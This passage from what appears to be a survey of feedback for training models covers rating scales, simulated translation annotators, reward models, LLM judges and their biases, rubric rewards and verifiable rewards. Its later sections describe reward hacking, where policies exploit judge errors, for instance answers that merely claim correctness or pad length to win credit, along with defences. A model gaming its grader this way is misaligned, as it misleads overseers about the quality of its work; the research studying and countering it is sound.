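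White and colleagues' user study, by contrast, seems to favour ratings. Twenty people gave ratings for 30 minutes and pairwise preferences for another 30, and the ratings led to similar or better agents. The ratings had only two classes, so this is evidence for yes-or-no judgements over comparisons. The study gave both methods equal human time. People made about 14 ratings or 8.7 comparisons a minute, but each comparison involved two clips, so they judged more clips when comparing. Hindemith and colleagues instead matched the algorithms by the number of robot movements, which are scarcer than human time when a physical robot has to perform each one.

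Clear end points can make ratings more consistent. In *How Much Progress Did I Make?* (Yu, Fang and colleagues, 2024), one group rated a tea-making robot from 0 to 100 and another estimated what percentage of the task was complete. In one video, the robot dropped the cup at the start but carried on with the other steps. By the end, the ratings averaged 91 because people were judging the latest movements, while the progress estimates averaged 23. The progress estimates for that video also varied less between people, with a standard deviation of 15.6 compared with 28.3 for the ratings. In a separate test on simpler tasks, estimating progress took no more effort than rating.

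The benefits of a scale are therefore most likely to outweigh its extra noise when attempts differ in degree and raters know what both ends of the scale mean. The program should also interpret each rating relative to others from the same person, preferably from around the same time. If it uses the raw numbers, two buttons are safer, because Yu and colleagues' robot learned no better from unfiltered ratings than from "good" and "bad".

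## Numeric scores from simulated annotators in machine translation

Someone who reads two languages can rate a translation much faster than write one, but translation programs learn mainly from reference translations written by people. If programs could learn from ratings, developers could use quick judgements from readers, such as the one to five stars that Facebook let users give its translations. But people rate translations as inconsistently as they rate robots. In *Reinforcement Learning for Bandit Neural Machine Translation with Simulated Human Feedback*, Nguyen, Daumé and Boyd-Graber (2017) studied how much this inconsistency affects learning, using simulated ratings instead of human raters. They computed a score for each translation, distorted it in ways that imitate human ratings, and trained a translation program on the result. Simulated annotators cost almost nothing, and researchers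 can increase one kind of error while leaving out the others.

### One translation, one score

In each round, the program receives a German or Chinese sentence, samples one English translation from its policy and gets a numeric score for it. It receives no reference translation and no score for any alternative. Researchers call this bandit feedback, after the slot machines known as one-armed bandits, because a gambler learns only what the chosen machine pays. With a vocabulary of 50,000 words, a 20-word sentence has about 10⁹⁴ possible translations, and the program gets a score for only one. Nearly all are nonsense, so the policy first has to learn from reference translations until it translates reasonably well.

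The score that stands in for an expert's opinion is a version of BLEU, a standard measure that compares a translation with a reference. BLEU calculates the share of the translation's words that also occur in the reference, does the same for sequences of two, three and four words, and takes the geometric mean of the four shares. It also penalises translations that are too short. A single sentence often has no matching four-word sequence, which would make the score zero, so Nguyen and colleagues use a smoothed version that adds one to the counts.

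Suppose the reference is "a heavy storm hit the capital last night" and the program writes "a heavy storm reached the capital last night". Seven of the eight words match, as do five of the seven pairs, three of the six triples and one of the five four-word sequences. If the smoothing applies to sequences of two or more words, the score is

$$\left(\tfrac{7}{8}\cdot\tfrac{6}{8}\cdot\tfrac{4}{7}\cdot\tfrac{2}{6}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.59$$

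A person would probably give this translation nearly full marks. BLEU is therefore a rather odd substitute for an expert's rating, but its scores are perfectly consistent, which makes them a convenient starting point for adding errors.

The training method is an actor-critic algorithm. The actor is the translation policy, and the critic, like the value network in PPO, predicts the final score from the source sentence and the words written so far. If R is the score of the translation ŷ and V is the critic's prediction before word t, the policy's weights move in the direction

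$$\sum_{t=1}^{m}\left[R(\hat y) - V(\hat y_{<t})\right]\nabla_\theta \log P_\theta(\hat y_t \mid \hat y_{<t})$$

This is REINFORCE with a separate baseline for each word. For example, a three-word translation might score 0.34, with the critic predicting 0.30, 0.45 and 0.25 before its three words. Subtracting each prediction from the score gives the words advantages of +0.04, −0.11 and +0.09. The second word's advantage is negative because the prediction before it was higher than the actual score, and the prediction fell to 0.25 after it. The critic learns by reducing the squared difference between its predictions and the actual score.

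Nguyen and colleagues first tried a critic that estimates Q, the expected score for every possible next word, but did not get reasonable results. An earlier team had succeeded with such a critic, but it had access to the reference translation and received a reward after every word. Without this information, the Q critic has to estimate values for thousands of words that the policy almost never chooses, and it often overestimates them. A critic that predicts V has to estimate only one number at each position.

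### Three ways to distort a score

The first distortion imitates a coarse scale, such as stars. It rounds the true score s to the nearest of g + 1 equally spaced values:

$$s' = \frac{\text{round}(g s)}{g}$$

With g = 5, a true score of 0.34 becomes round(1.7)/5 = 0.4. With g = 1, the rater can only give 0 or 1, so 0.34 becomes 0.

The second distortion imitates disagreement among raters. Nguyen and colleagues took 7,200 translated sentences that several online workers had each rated, treated the average rating as the truth, and measured how far individual ratings strayed from it. Raters mostly agreed on very good and very bad translations and disagreed about those in between. A translation with an average of 50 out of 100 could easily get anything from 20 to 80. The simulated rating comes from a normal distribution around the true score:

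$$s' \sim \mathcal{N}\left(s,\ \lambda\,\sigma(s)^2\right), \qquad \sigma(s) = \begin{cases} 0.64s - 0.02 & \text{if } s < 50 \\ -0.67s + 67 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here s is on a 100-point scale, and λ = 1 reproduces the variance in the human data. For a true score of 34, the standard deviation is 0.64 × 34 − 0.02, or about 22 points, so roughly two-thirds of the ratings fall between 12 and 56. (Nguyen and colleagues use this formula to represent experts, although the workers were not experts. The workers also had a reference translation in front of them, which an ordinary reader would not.)

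The third distortion imitates raters who are harsh or generous throughout:

$$s' = s^{\rho}$$

An exponent above 1 lowers every score between 0 and 1, and an exponent below 1 raises it. With an exponent of ρ = 2, a score of 0.34 becomes 0.12.

| Distortion | Setting | What a true score of 0.34 becomes |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse bins | g = 10 | 0.3 |
| Coarse bins | g = 5 | 0.4 |
| Coarse bins | g = 1 | 0 |
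| Variance | λ = 0.2 | 0.34, give or take 0.10 |
| Variance | λ = 1 | 0.34, give or take 0.22 |
| Skew | ρ = 0.5 (generous) | 0.58 |
| Skew | ρ = 2 (harsh) | 0.12 |
| Skew | ρ = 4 (very harsh) | 0.01 |

### What the translators learned

Nguyen and colleagues trained their policies on transcripts of TED talks. They first pre-trained the policies for about ten passes over some 190,000 sentences with references, then trained them for one pass over about 165,000 sentences with scores only. For comparison, they also trained the same pre-trained models for one more pass with references instead of scores. They repeated both tests with weak models pre-trained for only one pass.

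The table shows the gains from undistorted scores, with BLEU on a scale from 0 to 100. Per-sentence BLEU is the average score of the translations the policy sampled during training. Held-out BLEU measures translations of new text.

| Starting model | Per-sentence gain from scores | Per-sentence gain from references | Held-out gain from scores | Held-out gain from references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
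| German–English, full | +2.82 | +0.07 | +1.82 | +1.48 |
| Chinese–English, full | +1.08 | +0.36 | +0.86 | +1.18 |
| German–English, weak | +7.07 | +2.94 | +1.61 | +3.94 |
| Chinese–English, weak | +3.60 | +1.11 | +0.92 | +2.31 |

Scores have a large advantage over references in the per-sentence columns, partly because over 95% of the sentences in the scoring stage had already appeared in pre-training. The full models had seen most of these references about ten times, so they could learn little from another pass. Training on scores also directly optimized the measure used in those columns. On new text, references did better in three of the four cases. The results therefore support scores as a cheap substitute where nobody has written references, but give little reason to prefer them otherwise.

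When the scores were grouped into six or more bins, the program gained as much in per-sentence BLEU as with exact scores. Even with only 0 and 1, it gained at least a point. However, the simulated rater always used the same cut-off between 0 and 1, so the binary result shows the effect of a coarse scale without the inconsistency of real clicks.

Skew also did little harm. For most values of ρ, the program kept at least 90% of its gain. A harsh rater still gives the better of two translations the higher score, and the critic learns to predict low scores, so better translations still get higher advantages. The exception was ρ = 4, where the Chinese–English system lost 35% of its gain. At that setting, scores of 0.3 and 0.4 become 0.008 and 0.026, which leaves almost no difference to learn from.

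Variance in the scores reduced the program's gain the most. About a fifth of the human level of variance caused no loss, but the full human level reduced the gain by about 30%. Random errors tend to cancel over many ratings, but a program that gets one score per sentence has few chances to average them out.

### Whether the score did the teaching

Two years later, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019), in *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, questioned whether such gains come from the scores. They trained a German–English system with REINFORCE and raised its BLEU from 30.31 to 30.73. When they instead gave every translation a reward of 1, BLEU reached 30.72. They argue that a constant positive reward makes whatever the policy samples more likely, and the policy mostly samples words that already have high probability. Its top choices therefore become more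 probable, which can raise BLEU without teaching it anything about translation. In their simulations, REINFORCE rarely made the correct word the most probable unless it had started among the top two or three.

In *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021) found that the gain from rewards depends on how much the policy has left to learn. On text like the system's training data, rewards added only about half a point of BLEU. When they adapted a system trained on other text to TED talks, its BLEU score rose from 20.35 to 22.62 with plain REINFORCE and to 24.53 with an average-reward baseline, but stayed at 20.35 with a constant reward.

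Nguyen and colleagues trained on familiar sentences, where Choshen and colleagues' explanation is most plausible. However, if the reward were constant, Nguyen and colleagues' critic would soon learn to predict it, leaving advantages close to zero. Their gains also shrank as they added noise to the scores, so the program was evidently learning from them.

The model was learning to raise BLEU, which does not guarantee that readers will prefer its translations. *Neural Machine Translation* (2019), a review of the field, notes that a Google team improved BLEU by reinforcement learning but saw no corresponding improvement in human evaluations. *Bridging the Gap*, a survey of feedback for language generation by Fernandes, Madaan and colleagues, warns that automatic measures often stop matching human judgement when a model is optimised too heavily for them. This is a form of reward hacking, and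 an experiment that uses BLEU for both training and evaluation cannot detect it.

### Star ratings from shoppers

*Can Neural Machine Translation be Improved with User Feedback?* (Kreutzer, Khadivi and colleagues, 2018) reports the first large test with real users. It used 148,000 star ratings that eBay shoppers had given to Spanish translations of about 69,000 English product titles. The system's BLEU score fell from 28.38 to 28.19 after training on these ratings, and it was also 28.19 when the researchers assigned the ratings to translations at random.

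To find out why, they asked three bilingual experts to rate 1,000 of the titles again. The experts' average ratings did not correlate with the shoppers' (−0.05). Shoppers gave one translated title, for bean plants, a single star, while the experts gave it an average of 4.66. The experts also agreed little with each other. Their kappa was 0.12, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. Half of all the titles had five stars. Shoppers may have been rating the product, its photograph or their purchase, and nobody had told them what three or four stars should mean.

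A reward model predicted the shoppers' star ratings poorly, with a correlation of only 0.12, while the same kind of model trained to predict BLEU reached 0.88. BLEU depends only on the words of the translation and its reference, so a network can learn to approximate it, but much of what determined the star ratings was not in the text. A simulated rater built on BLEU is therefore easier to learn from than the shoppers, even apart from any difference in noise.

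The system did improve when it treated eBay's stored translations as references, reaching 34.47. Using only five-star translations gave 34.35 and a random selection of the same size gave 34.16, so selecting by star rating made no statistically significant difference.

Shoppers' searches were more useful than their star ratings. When someone searched in Spanish and then clicked on a translated title, the researchers rewarded the words in the title that matched the search. This brought BLEU to 34.52. The translations contained 68% of the search words, compared with 46% for the original system and 63% for the best systems trained only on stored translations. Shoppers clicked because they were trying to find something, so their clicks were less open to the distractions that affected the star ratings.

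### Ratings from careful readers

Kreutzer, Uyheng and Riezler collected ratings under better conditions in a second 2018 study, *Reliability and Learnability of Human Bandit Feedback for Sequence-to-Sequence Reinforcement Learning*. University students fluent in German and English judged 800 translations from TED talks. Sixteen students rated single translations from 1 to 5, and fourteen others chose the better of two translations or indicated no preference. Some items appeared twice so that the researchers could check each student's consistency.

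The table gives Krippendorff's alpha, another measure of agreement, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. The researchers standardised the ratings by subtracting each student's average rating and dividing by that student's standard deviation, which removes differences in how harshly students rate and how much of the scale they use.

| Feedback | Agreement between students | Agreement with own earlier answer |
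|---|---|---|
| Five-point ratings | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| Five-point, standardised | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Five-point, standardised, 8 most consistent students | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Pairwise choices | 0.24 | 0.51 |
| Pairwise choices, 5 most consistent students | 0.39 | 0.73 |

Students were somewhat more consistent with themselves when choosing the better of two translations than when giving scores, but the difference was not significant. They found it hard to choose when the two translations were similar or equally bad. Pairwise choices can't be standardised as scores can, because a choice records only which translation is better.

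The researchers then used the feedback to adapt a general translation system to TED talks. They tried using the 800 scores directly, and also trained reward models to score new translations. For comparison, they repeated each test with noise-free BLEU scores for the same 800 translations.

| Training signal | Gain with BLEU scores | Gain with students' judgements |
|---|---|---|
| 800 scores used directly | +0.5 | +0.5 |
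| Reward model from scores | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Reward model from pairs | +0.8 | +0.8 |
| BLEU for every new translation | +5.5 | Not tested |

Real ratings were nearly as useful as simulated ones, and five-point ratings were more useful than pairs. The last row suggests that the small amount of feedback limited the gains far more than the students' inconsistency did. Because 800 judgements are too few to train a reward model from scratch, the researchers added 90,000 other translations with BLEU scores, which supplied about four in five of the training examples. The reward models that learned from students therefore also learned partly from simulated feedback, and some of the 1.1 points may come from BLEU.

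The students also worked under favourable conditions. They knew both languages, had instructions and rated only the translation, and the researchers averaged several people's standardised ratings for each item. Few of these conditions apply when an eBay shopper clicks a rating once. Together, the two studies suggest that Nguyen and colleagues' optimism is justified for careful raters but not for casual ones, although the team hoped to learn from both.

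### What simulated noise leaves out

The variance formula makes the spread of the ratings depend only on the true score. Two translations with a true score of 34 get equally noisy ratings, even if one is a short greeting and the other a long legal sentence. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that real noise probably depends on the input. The students' comments support this, since the students struggled with ungrammatical source sentences and with long translations that contained few but serious errors. If some kinds of sentence get much noisier ratings than others, a program may learn well on average but learn nothing about the noisier kinds.

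The simulation also distorts scores in only one way at a time. Nguyen and colleagues note that real raters tend to be either harsh or generous, but in each of their skew experiments every rating has the same ρ. Suppose half of the raters are harsh (ρ = 2) and half are generous (ρ = 0.5). A translation with a true score of 0.34 then gets 0.12 from a harsh rater and 0.58 from a generous one. The standard deviation is 0.23, about as large as that of the human-level noise that reduced the program's gain by 30%. Standardising each rater's scores would remove much of this spread, but only if the developer has enough ratings from each person.

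Errors that raters share are more serious, because collecting more ratings does not remove them. If most readers give too much credit to fluent English, fluency becomes part of the reward, and training will push the policy toward it even when accuracy suffers. The skew formula represents only a mild shared bias, because it never changes which of two translations scores higher. A reader who cannot understand the source may prefer a smooth mistranslation to a clumsy but accurate sentence, and none of the three distortions simulates this kind of reversal.

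Commercial systems also collect feedback differently. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback in Real-World Sequence-to-Sequence Tasks*, Kreutzer, Riezler and Lawrence (2020) point out that a company normally shows users its most likely translation, whereas the simulated program samples translations to try alternatives. Companies also avoid updating a live system from each rating, because some users are hostile and others' feedback is easy to misread. They store the ratings and later train the system on translations that an older version produced.

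Later work checks simulated annotators, now usually language models, directly against people. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), a set of tools for research on pairwise feedback, compared its simulated annotators with 13 crowdworkers. Agreement was high, and both groups favoured longer answers and lists. The simulated annotators also had some biases of their own, and the best training settings for simulated feedback differed from those for human feedback. A developer who tunes a method on simulated raters may therefore have to tune it again for human raters.

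Agreement figures alone don't show how much agreement is enough for a model to replace human annotators. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) compares the model with each human annotator in turn. The model passes a comparison if it matches the other annotators about as well as that person does, with an allowance for the model's lower cost. It qualifies as a replacement if it passes at least half of the comparisons. *AltRA-Test* (2026) instead compares agreement within an all-human panel to agreement within a panel of people and a model. This method works even when different people have labelled different items, and about 100 items are often enough.

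A pass means little if the human annotators barely agree with each other. If they disagree as much as the experts who rated the eBay titles, a model could pass by being no more erratic than they are, so *AltRA-Test* recommends reporting human agreement alongside the verdict. The test also cannot detect errors that the model shares with the annotators, such as giving high scores to fluent mistranslations.

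## Scores from models that stand in for human raters

Developers use a second language model to score a chatbot's answers because people cannot rate every attempt. BLEU scores a translation by comparing it with a reference that somebody has already written, but most requests to a chatbot have many good answers and no reference. The second model may be a reward model trained on people's ratings, or a judge, which is an ordinary chat model instructed to mark each answer. Either can make mistakes that the policy learns to exploit.

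### Predicting ratings on five attributes

*HelpSteer2* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2024) describes how Nvidia collected scores for a reward model. About 1,000 people in the United States rated answers from 0 to 4 on helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. At least three people rated each answer, and each rater judged two answers to the same prompt in a row so that they could compare them. The finished set contains 21,362 answers.

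At first the raters' agreement on helpfulness was only 0.465, on a version of kappa that penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The team raised it to 0.706 by clarifying the guidelines, adding checks and removing unreliable raters, and then to 0.791 by dropping the answers that raters still disagreed on. By then the team had discarded about half of all the ratings, so the last figure describes answers that people agree on fairly easily.

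The reward model is Llama 3 70B with one added layer, which turns the network's representation of the finished answer into five numbers. Training minimises the squared difference between these predictions ŝ and the human ratings s:

$$L = \frac{1}{5}\sum_{k=1}^{5}(\hat s_k - s_k)^2$$

To get a single reward, Wang and colleagues add three of the predictions with fixed weights:

$$R = 0.65\,\hat s_{\text{helpful}} + 0.8\,\hat s_{\text{correct}} + 0.45\,\hat s_{\text{coherent}}$$

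Suppose a neat explanation that ends in 17 × 24 = 398 is scored 1 for helpfulness, 0 for correctness and 4 for coherence. With weights of 0.65, 0.8 and 0.45, its reward is 0.65 + 0 + 1.8 = 2.45. A bare "408" with scores of 3, 4 and 3 gets 1.95 + 3.2 + 1.35 = 6.5. These weights best separated good answers from bad on RewardBench, a test in which a reward model has to pick the better of two answers. Human ratings of helpfulness and correctness had a correlation of 0.94, so these two terms measure nearly the same thing.

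Verbosity has no weight in the reward, but Wang and colleagues argue that predicting it separately helps the network distinguish length from quality. Regression also gives scores a fixed scale. A Bradley–Terry model learns only the differences in score between answers to the same prompt, so an answer that scores 4 on one prompt may be no better than an answer that scores 2 on another.

The model chose correctly on 88.8% of RewardBench, compared with 73.9% for the same network trained on an older set of pairwise preferences. That network scored only 66.1% when trained on the first HelpSteer data, which used the same five scales but had one rater per answer and weaker answers. A numeric scale alone therefore does not explain the 88.8%. Training a policy with PPO on the combined reward raised its MT-Bench score from 7.96 to 8.13 out of 10 but lowered its score on TruthfulQA, a test of factual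 accuracy, from 60.3% to 56.3%.

### Asking a language model for a mark

A judge needs no training on ratings. The prompt describes the scale, and the judge writes a number. A program can also use the probabilities that the judge assigns to each possible mark k and take the average:

$$s = \sum_k k\,p_k$$

*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient* (2026) compares averaging the possible marks, weighted by their probabilities, with taking the most likely mark. *Zero-shot Large Language Models for Automatic Readability Assessment* (2026) uses a similar average to grade texts. Suppose a judge gives one answer marks of 3, 4 and 5 with probabilities of 5%, 55% and 40%, and gives another answer the same marks with probabilities of 40%, 55% and 5%. The most likely mark is 4 for both, so it would not train a policy to prefer either answer. The weighted averages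 are 4.35 and 3.65, so using them would reward the first answer more.

The program that extracts a judge model's score must read the right number. *VLM Judges Can Rank but Cannot Score* (2026) points out that a judge that reasons before scoring may write other numbers first, such as the 2 in "Step 2". On a scale from 0 to 100, a score can take up several tokens. In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), averaging over the first token would have turned an 85 into an 8. The researchers instead made the judge write whole numbers in a fixed format, and it gave round numbers. This evidence comes from one judge, but it suggests that a 100-point scale may have far fewer levels in practice. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Grading Scale Impact on LLM-as-a-Judge*, found that models agreed best with people on a scale from 0 to 5.

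Recent measurements found a bias towards long answers in some judge models but not others, despite judges' reputation for it. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), three judges preferred answers with extra text, with bias scores from +0.24 to +0.44, while GPT-4o was nearly neutral (−0.04) and Claude preferred the shorter versions (−0.12). *Reliability without Validity* (2026) found almost no length bias in 21 judges on MT-Bench, less than 0.011 on its own measure, but warns that other tasks and instructions could give different results.

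Trained reward models can wrongly favour short answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested them on school mathematics problems. One model, Skywork-Qwen-8B, chose the correct solution 84.9% of the time when it was concise and 71.0% when it was verbose. A correction for length raised the model's accuracy on verbose correct solutions to 81.4% and barely changed its accuracy on concise ones. For DeBERTa, an older model that favoured long solutions, the same correction lowered accuracy on verbose correct solutions from 83.7% to 46.6%, with no gain on concise ones.

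A judge's preference for its own style is harder to measure, because a model that judges well may also write well. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore compares how often a judge prefers its own inferior answer with how often it prefers a similarly inferior answer from another model. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), ten judges seemed to favour their own selections, but the effect disappeared once the researchers controlled for quality and for differences between judges. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites other studies that found that judges prefer models from their own family. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) found that the style of the answers and the judge's training both affect the bias.

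In reinforcement learning, the baseline cancels any bonus that all the attempts share. A judge's bias towards its own style matters when some attempts are closer to that style than others, because training then moves the policy towards it.

### Turning a list of criteria into one number

A judge that has to give one overall mark must decide for itself what counts. Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024), in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, found that models are more accurate on narrow questions, such as whether a reply contains an apology. Their method, developed at OpenAI, splits a safety policy into yes-or-no statements about the reply, such as "refuses" or "judgmental". Despite the name, a language model decides whether each statement is true. Its probabilities of "yes" become features φ, which the method adds to the score from a reward model for helpfulness:

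$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{helpful}} + \sum_i w_i\,\phi_i$$

The policy says which replies are better. For example, a request for help with a crime should get a brief, polite refusal, a judgmental refusal is worse, and compliance is worst. Mu and colleagues had a model write replies of each quality and fitted the weights w to put them in this order. For a better reply a and a worse reply b, the loss is

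$$\max(0,\ 1 + R_{\text{total}}(b) - R_{\text{total}}(a))$$

which reaches zero once the better reply leads by at least one point. There are only about 20 weights for each type of reply, so a laptop can fit them in minutes.

For comparison, trained annotators gave replies a single overall rating from 1 to 7, and the researchers trained a reward model on the resulting preferences. Team members then judged the final chatbots without knowing which was which.

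| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Safe requests not refused | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 93.6% | 98.1% | 95.8 |
| Annotators' overall ratings | 100.0% | 84.7% | 91.7 |
| Rule Based Rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% | 97.1 |

F1 is the harmonic mean of the two percentages, so it treats an unsafe reply and a needless refusal as equally bad. A developer who cared more about unsafe replies might prefer the annotators' ratings. The method's lead of 1.3 points over no safety training is small relative to the standard errors of 0.7 and 0.8. It made a larger difference on unsafe requests from real conversations, where safe replies rose from 69% to 96%. The comparison with annotators changes both the source and the form of the judgements, so it does not show how much the criteria themselves contributed.

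Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, went further and gave every question its own criteria. A language model read a reference answer and wrote 7 to 20 criteria, which it labelled essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid. If criterion j has weight w and c is 1 when the answer meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

One question in their data asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis in the first four hours. The table applies four criteria, adapted from that question's rubric, to an invented answer that gives the wrong dose.

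| Criterion | Weight | Met? | Points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends about 150 mEq (essential) | 1.0 | No | 0 |
| Explains why the first dose should correct only part of the deficit (important) | 0.7 | Yes | 0.7 |
| Says that the base deficit indicates severe acidosis (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | 0.3 |
| Does not omit the risk of overcorrection (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | 0.9 |

The reward is 1.9/2.9, or about 0.66. An answer that gave only the right dose would get 1.0/2.9, or about 0.34. A weighted sum can therefore favour an answer that lacks the information the patient needs.

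Gunjal and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B with Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares each answer's score with the average for a group of answers to the same prompt, in this case 16. GPT-4o-mini was the judge. They compared the weighted sum of its separate verdicts with a single mark from 1 to 10, which it gave after seeing the criteria. The single mark did best overall, so most of the benefit came from showing the judge the criteria rather than from adding up separate verdicts. The table gives results on 1,000 questions from HealthBench, a test of medical conversations.

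| What the judge saw besides the question and answer | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Criteria that a model wrote without a reference | 32.0% |
| Criteria that people wrote | 34.8% |
| Criteria that a model wrote from a reference | 35.9% |

On HealthBench, scoring with either a reference answer or a set of criteria added about 8 points over scoring with neither, and scoring with criteria drawn from a reference answer added 12. The test suits a policy trained this way because it grades answers against criteria written by physicians, and the training questions came from the same collection. On GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test, the relative gain over scoring with neither was smaller, at most 7%.

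### When the score rises and the answers get worse

A judge's mark reflects both the quality of an answer and the judge's errors. Early in training, attempts vary widely in quality, so better answers mostly get higher marks. As the policy improves, its attempts become more alike in quality, and the judge's errors account for more of the difference in marks. Further training then favours answers that the judge overrates, a form of reward hacking called over-optimisation. *Chasing the Tail* (2025) argues that its severity depends mainly on how accurate the score is among the best answers.

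Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, measured this with two judges: GPT-4o-mini, which Gunjal and colleagues had used, and the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three still stronger models checked the judges' verdicts but played no part in training. At each checkpoint, the researchers took the criteria that the judge had just begun to credit and counted how many all three panel members rejected. The table shows the medical runs.

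| | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the panel before training | 82.9% | 92.1% |
| New credit that the whole panel rejected | 39%, rising to 65% | 15–21% throughout |
| Highest HealthBench score | 0.293 at step 200 | 0.319 at step 350 |
| HealthBench score at the end | 0.277 | 0.316 |
| Growth in answer length | 4.1 times | 2.8 times |

With GPT-4o-mini as the grader, the training score was still rising at the end of training, although the HealthBench score had peaked less than halfway through. A typical grading error was to accept an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A small penalty for drifting from the starting model did not prevent the decline in the HealthBench score.

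Even the stronger judge could not make up for what the criteria left out. The panel preferred the trained model to the original on 85.8% of prompts when it used the criteria, but preferred the original on 78.4% when it did not. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and much wordier. About 90% of the weight in the criteria rewarded including something, and only 9% concerned errors or unwanted content. However, in the comparison without the criteria, the panel was instructed to mark down long lists with mistakes, which may have widened the gap.

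GPT-4.1, not people, rated the trained models' answers in this experiment, using HealthBench criteria written by physicians. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) likewise found that answers covered more points after training but scored below the untrained model's for appropriateness on physicians' criteria kept out of training. Its judge was also a language model, calibrated against physicians. The evidence that people would rate the answers lower is therefore indirect, though several teams have found the same pattern.

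### Defences

A stronger judge gives the clearest improvement. In Mahmoud and colleagues' runs, it reduced the fall in overall quality on a seven-point scale from 2.26 to 0.95 points in medicine and from 1.65 to 0.31 in science. However, it costs more to run, and the original model still won most comparisons made without criteria.

Stopping training early requires a sign that the policy has stopped improving. Mahmoud and colleagues have the policy write answers with the criteria in its prompt, then compare the probability it assigns to those answers with and without the criteria. The gap narrows as the policy learns to meet the criteria without seeing them, and in every run it was smallest within 100 steps of the panel's highest score. On medical questions, stopping at the smallest gap lost at most 0.13% of that score, compared with 0.45–1.81% when they relied on the training score. Early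 stopping limits the damage but does not improve the reward.

Other defences change how the judge gives credit. In *MetaRubric* (2026), training scores rose while a panel's scores fell, and judges sometimes gave credit for information that was entirely absent, which the paper's method subtracts. *OPD Before RL* (2026) found that the judge gave high marks to answers that merely claimed to be correct. Those marks fell when the judge had to quote supporting text and was told to ignore such claims. The same paper also shows that a fixed list of criteria can stop distinguishing between answers. After 600 training steps, all eight answers got full marks on 41.2% of prompts, so the criteria score gave the model nothing to learn from on those prompts.

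*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* groups criteria and gives credit only if every criterion in a group is met, so an answer cannot make up for missing an essential criterion by meeting easy ones. In the bicarbonate example, a group containing the dose and the warning would earn nothing if the dose was wrong. This improved appropriateness without reducing coverage. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) hides some criteria during training, which makes it harder for the policy to tailor its answers to a fixed list and needs no extra calls to the judge. Where a program can check some of the answers, developers can also add rewards from those checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey, cites a study in which combining the two kinds of reward worked better than using either alone. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) argues that correcting a single bias shifts the pressure of training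 elsewhere, so fixing one fault may still expose another.

### What is still human in the score

HelpSteer2's reward model learned from people's ratings of thousands of answers. For Rule Based Rewards, people wrote the policy and labelled 518 replies to tune the judge's instructions. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, a model wrote most of the criteria, and people contributed mainly through the reference answers, some of which may have come from stronger models. Criteria that a model drew from references worked about as well as criteria that people wrote, so people can contribute less directly without an obvious loss. When the model had no references, the result was 3.9 points lower.

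Mahmoud and colleagues compared their judges with medical and science experts on about 3,200 verdicts in each field. They measured agreement with macro-F1, which averages the scores for "pass" and "fail" verdicts so that the more common verdict does not count for more.

| Compared with human experts | Medicine | Science |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 76.3 | 74.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 80.2 | 80.1 |
| The three panel members | 79.7–80.9 | 79.4–81.3 |

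The panel's figures are reportedly within the range of agreement between human experts on similar tests. HelpSteer2's kappa rose from 0.465 before cleaning to 0.791 after it, which shows how much agreement among people depends on the raters and on which answers remain. Kappa and macro-F1 are not directly comparable, however. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (2026) warns that a judge can match people's average agreement and still have its own biases.

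A judge's agreement with experts on a fixed set of answers is also a poor guide to how accurately it scores during training. GPT-4o-mini was only 4 to 6 points behind GPT-OSS-120B in agreement with the experts, yet by the end of the medical run about two-thirds of the new credit it gave was wrong in the panel's view, compared with about a fifth for GPT-OSS-120B. The experts had labelled answers from GPT-4 models, which had not been trained to score well with either judge.

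## Rewards that a program computes from rules, for reasoning

When a mathematics problem has a known answer, a program can compare the model's answer with it, so no judge is needed. For code, a program can run what the model wrote on a set of test cases. Both checks take very little compute, and neither uses a reward model that the policy could exploit. Researchers call this reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Despite the name, a checking program can also make mistakes.

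### DeepSeek-R1-Zero

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, made the method widely known. In the first experiment, the team trained a model called R1-Zero, starting from DeepSeek-V3-Base. They skipped the usual stage in which a model imitates worked solutions because they suspected that human solutions would limit what the model tried.

R1-Zero's reward was the sum of the scores from an accuracy check and a format check, weighted equally. In mathematics, the accuracy check compared the model's final answer with a reference answer, and the model had to put its answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a program could find it. For programming problems, the accuracy check ran the model's code on test cases. The format check rewarded the model for enclosing its reasoning between two markers, separate from the final answer, but neither check assessed the reasoning itself.

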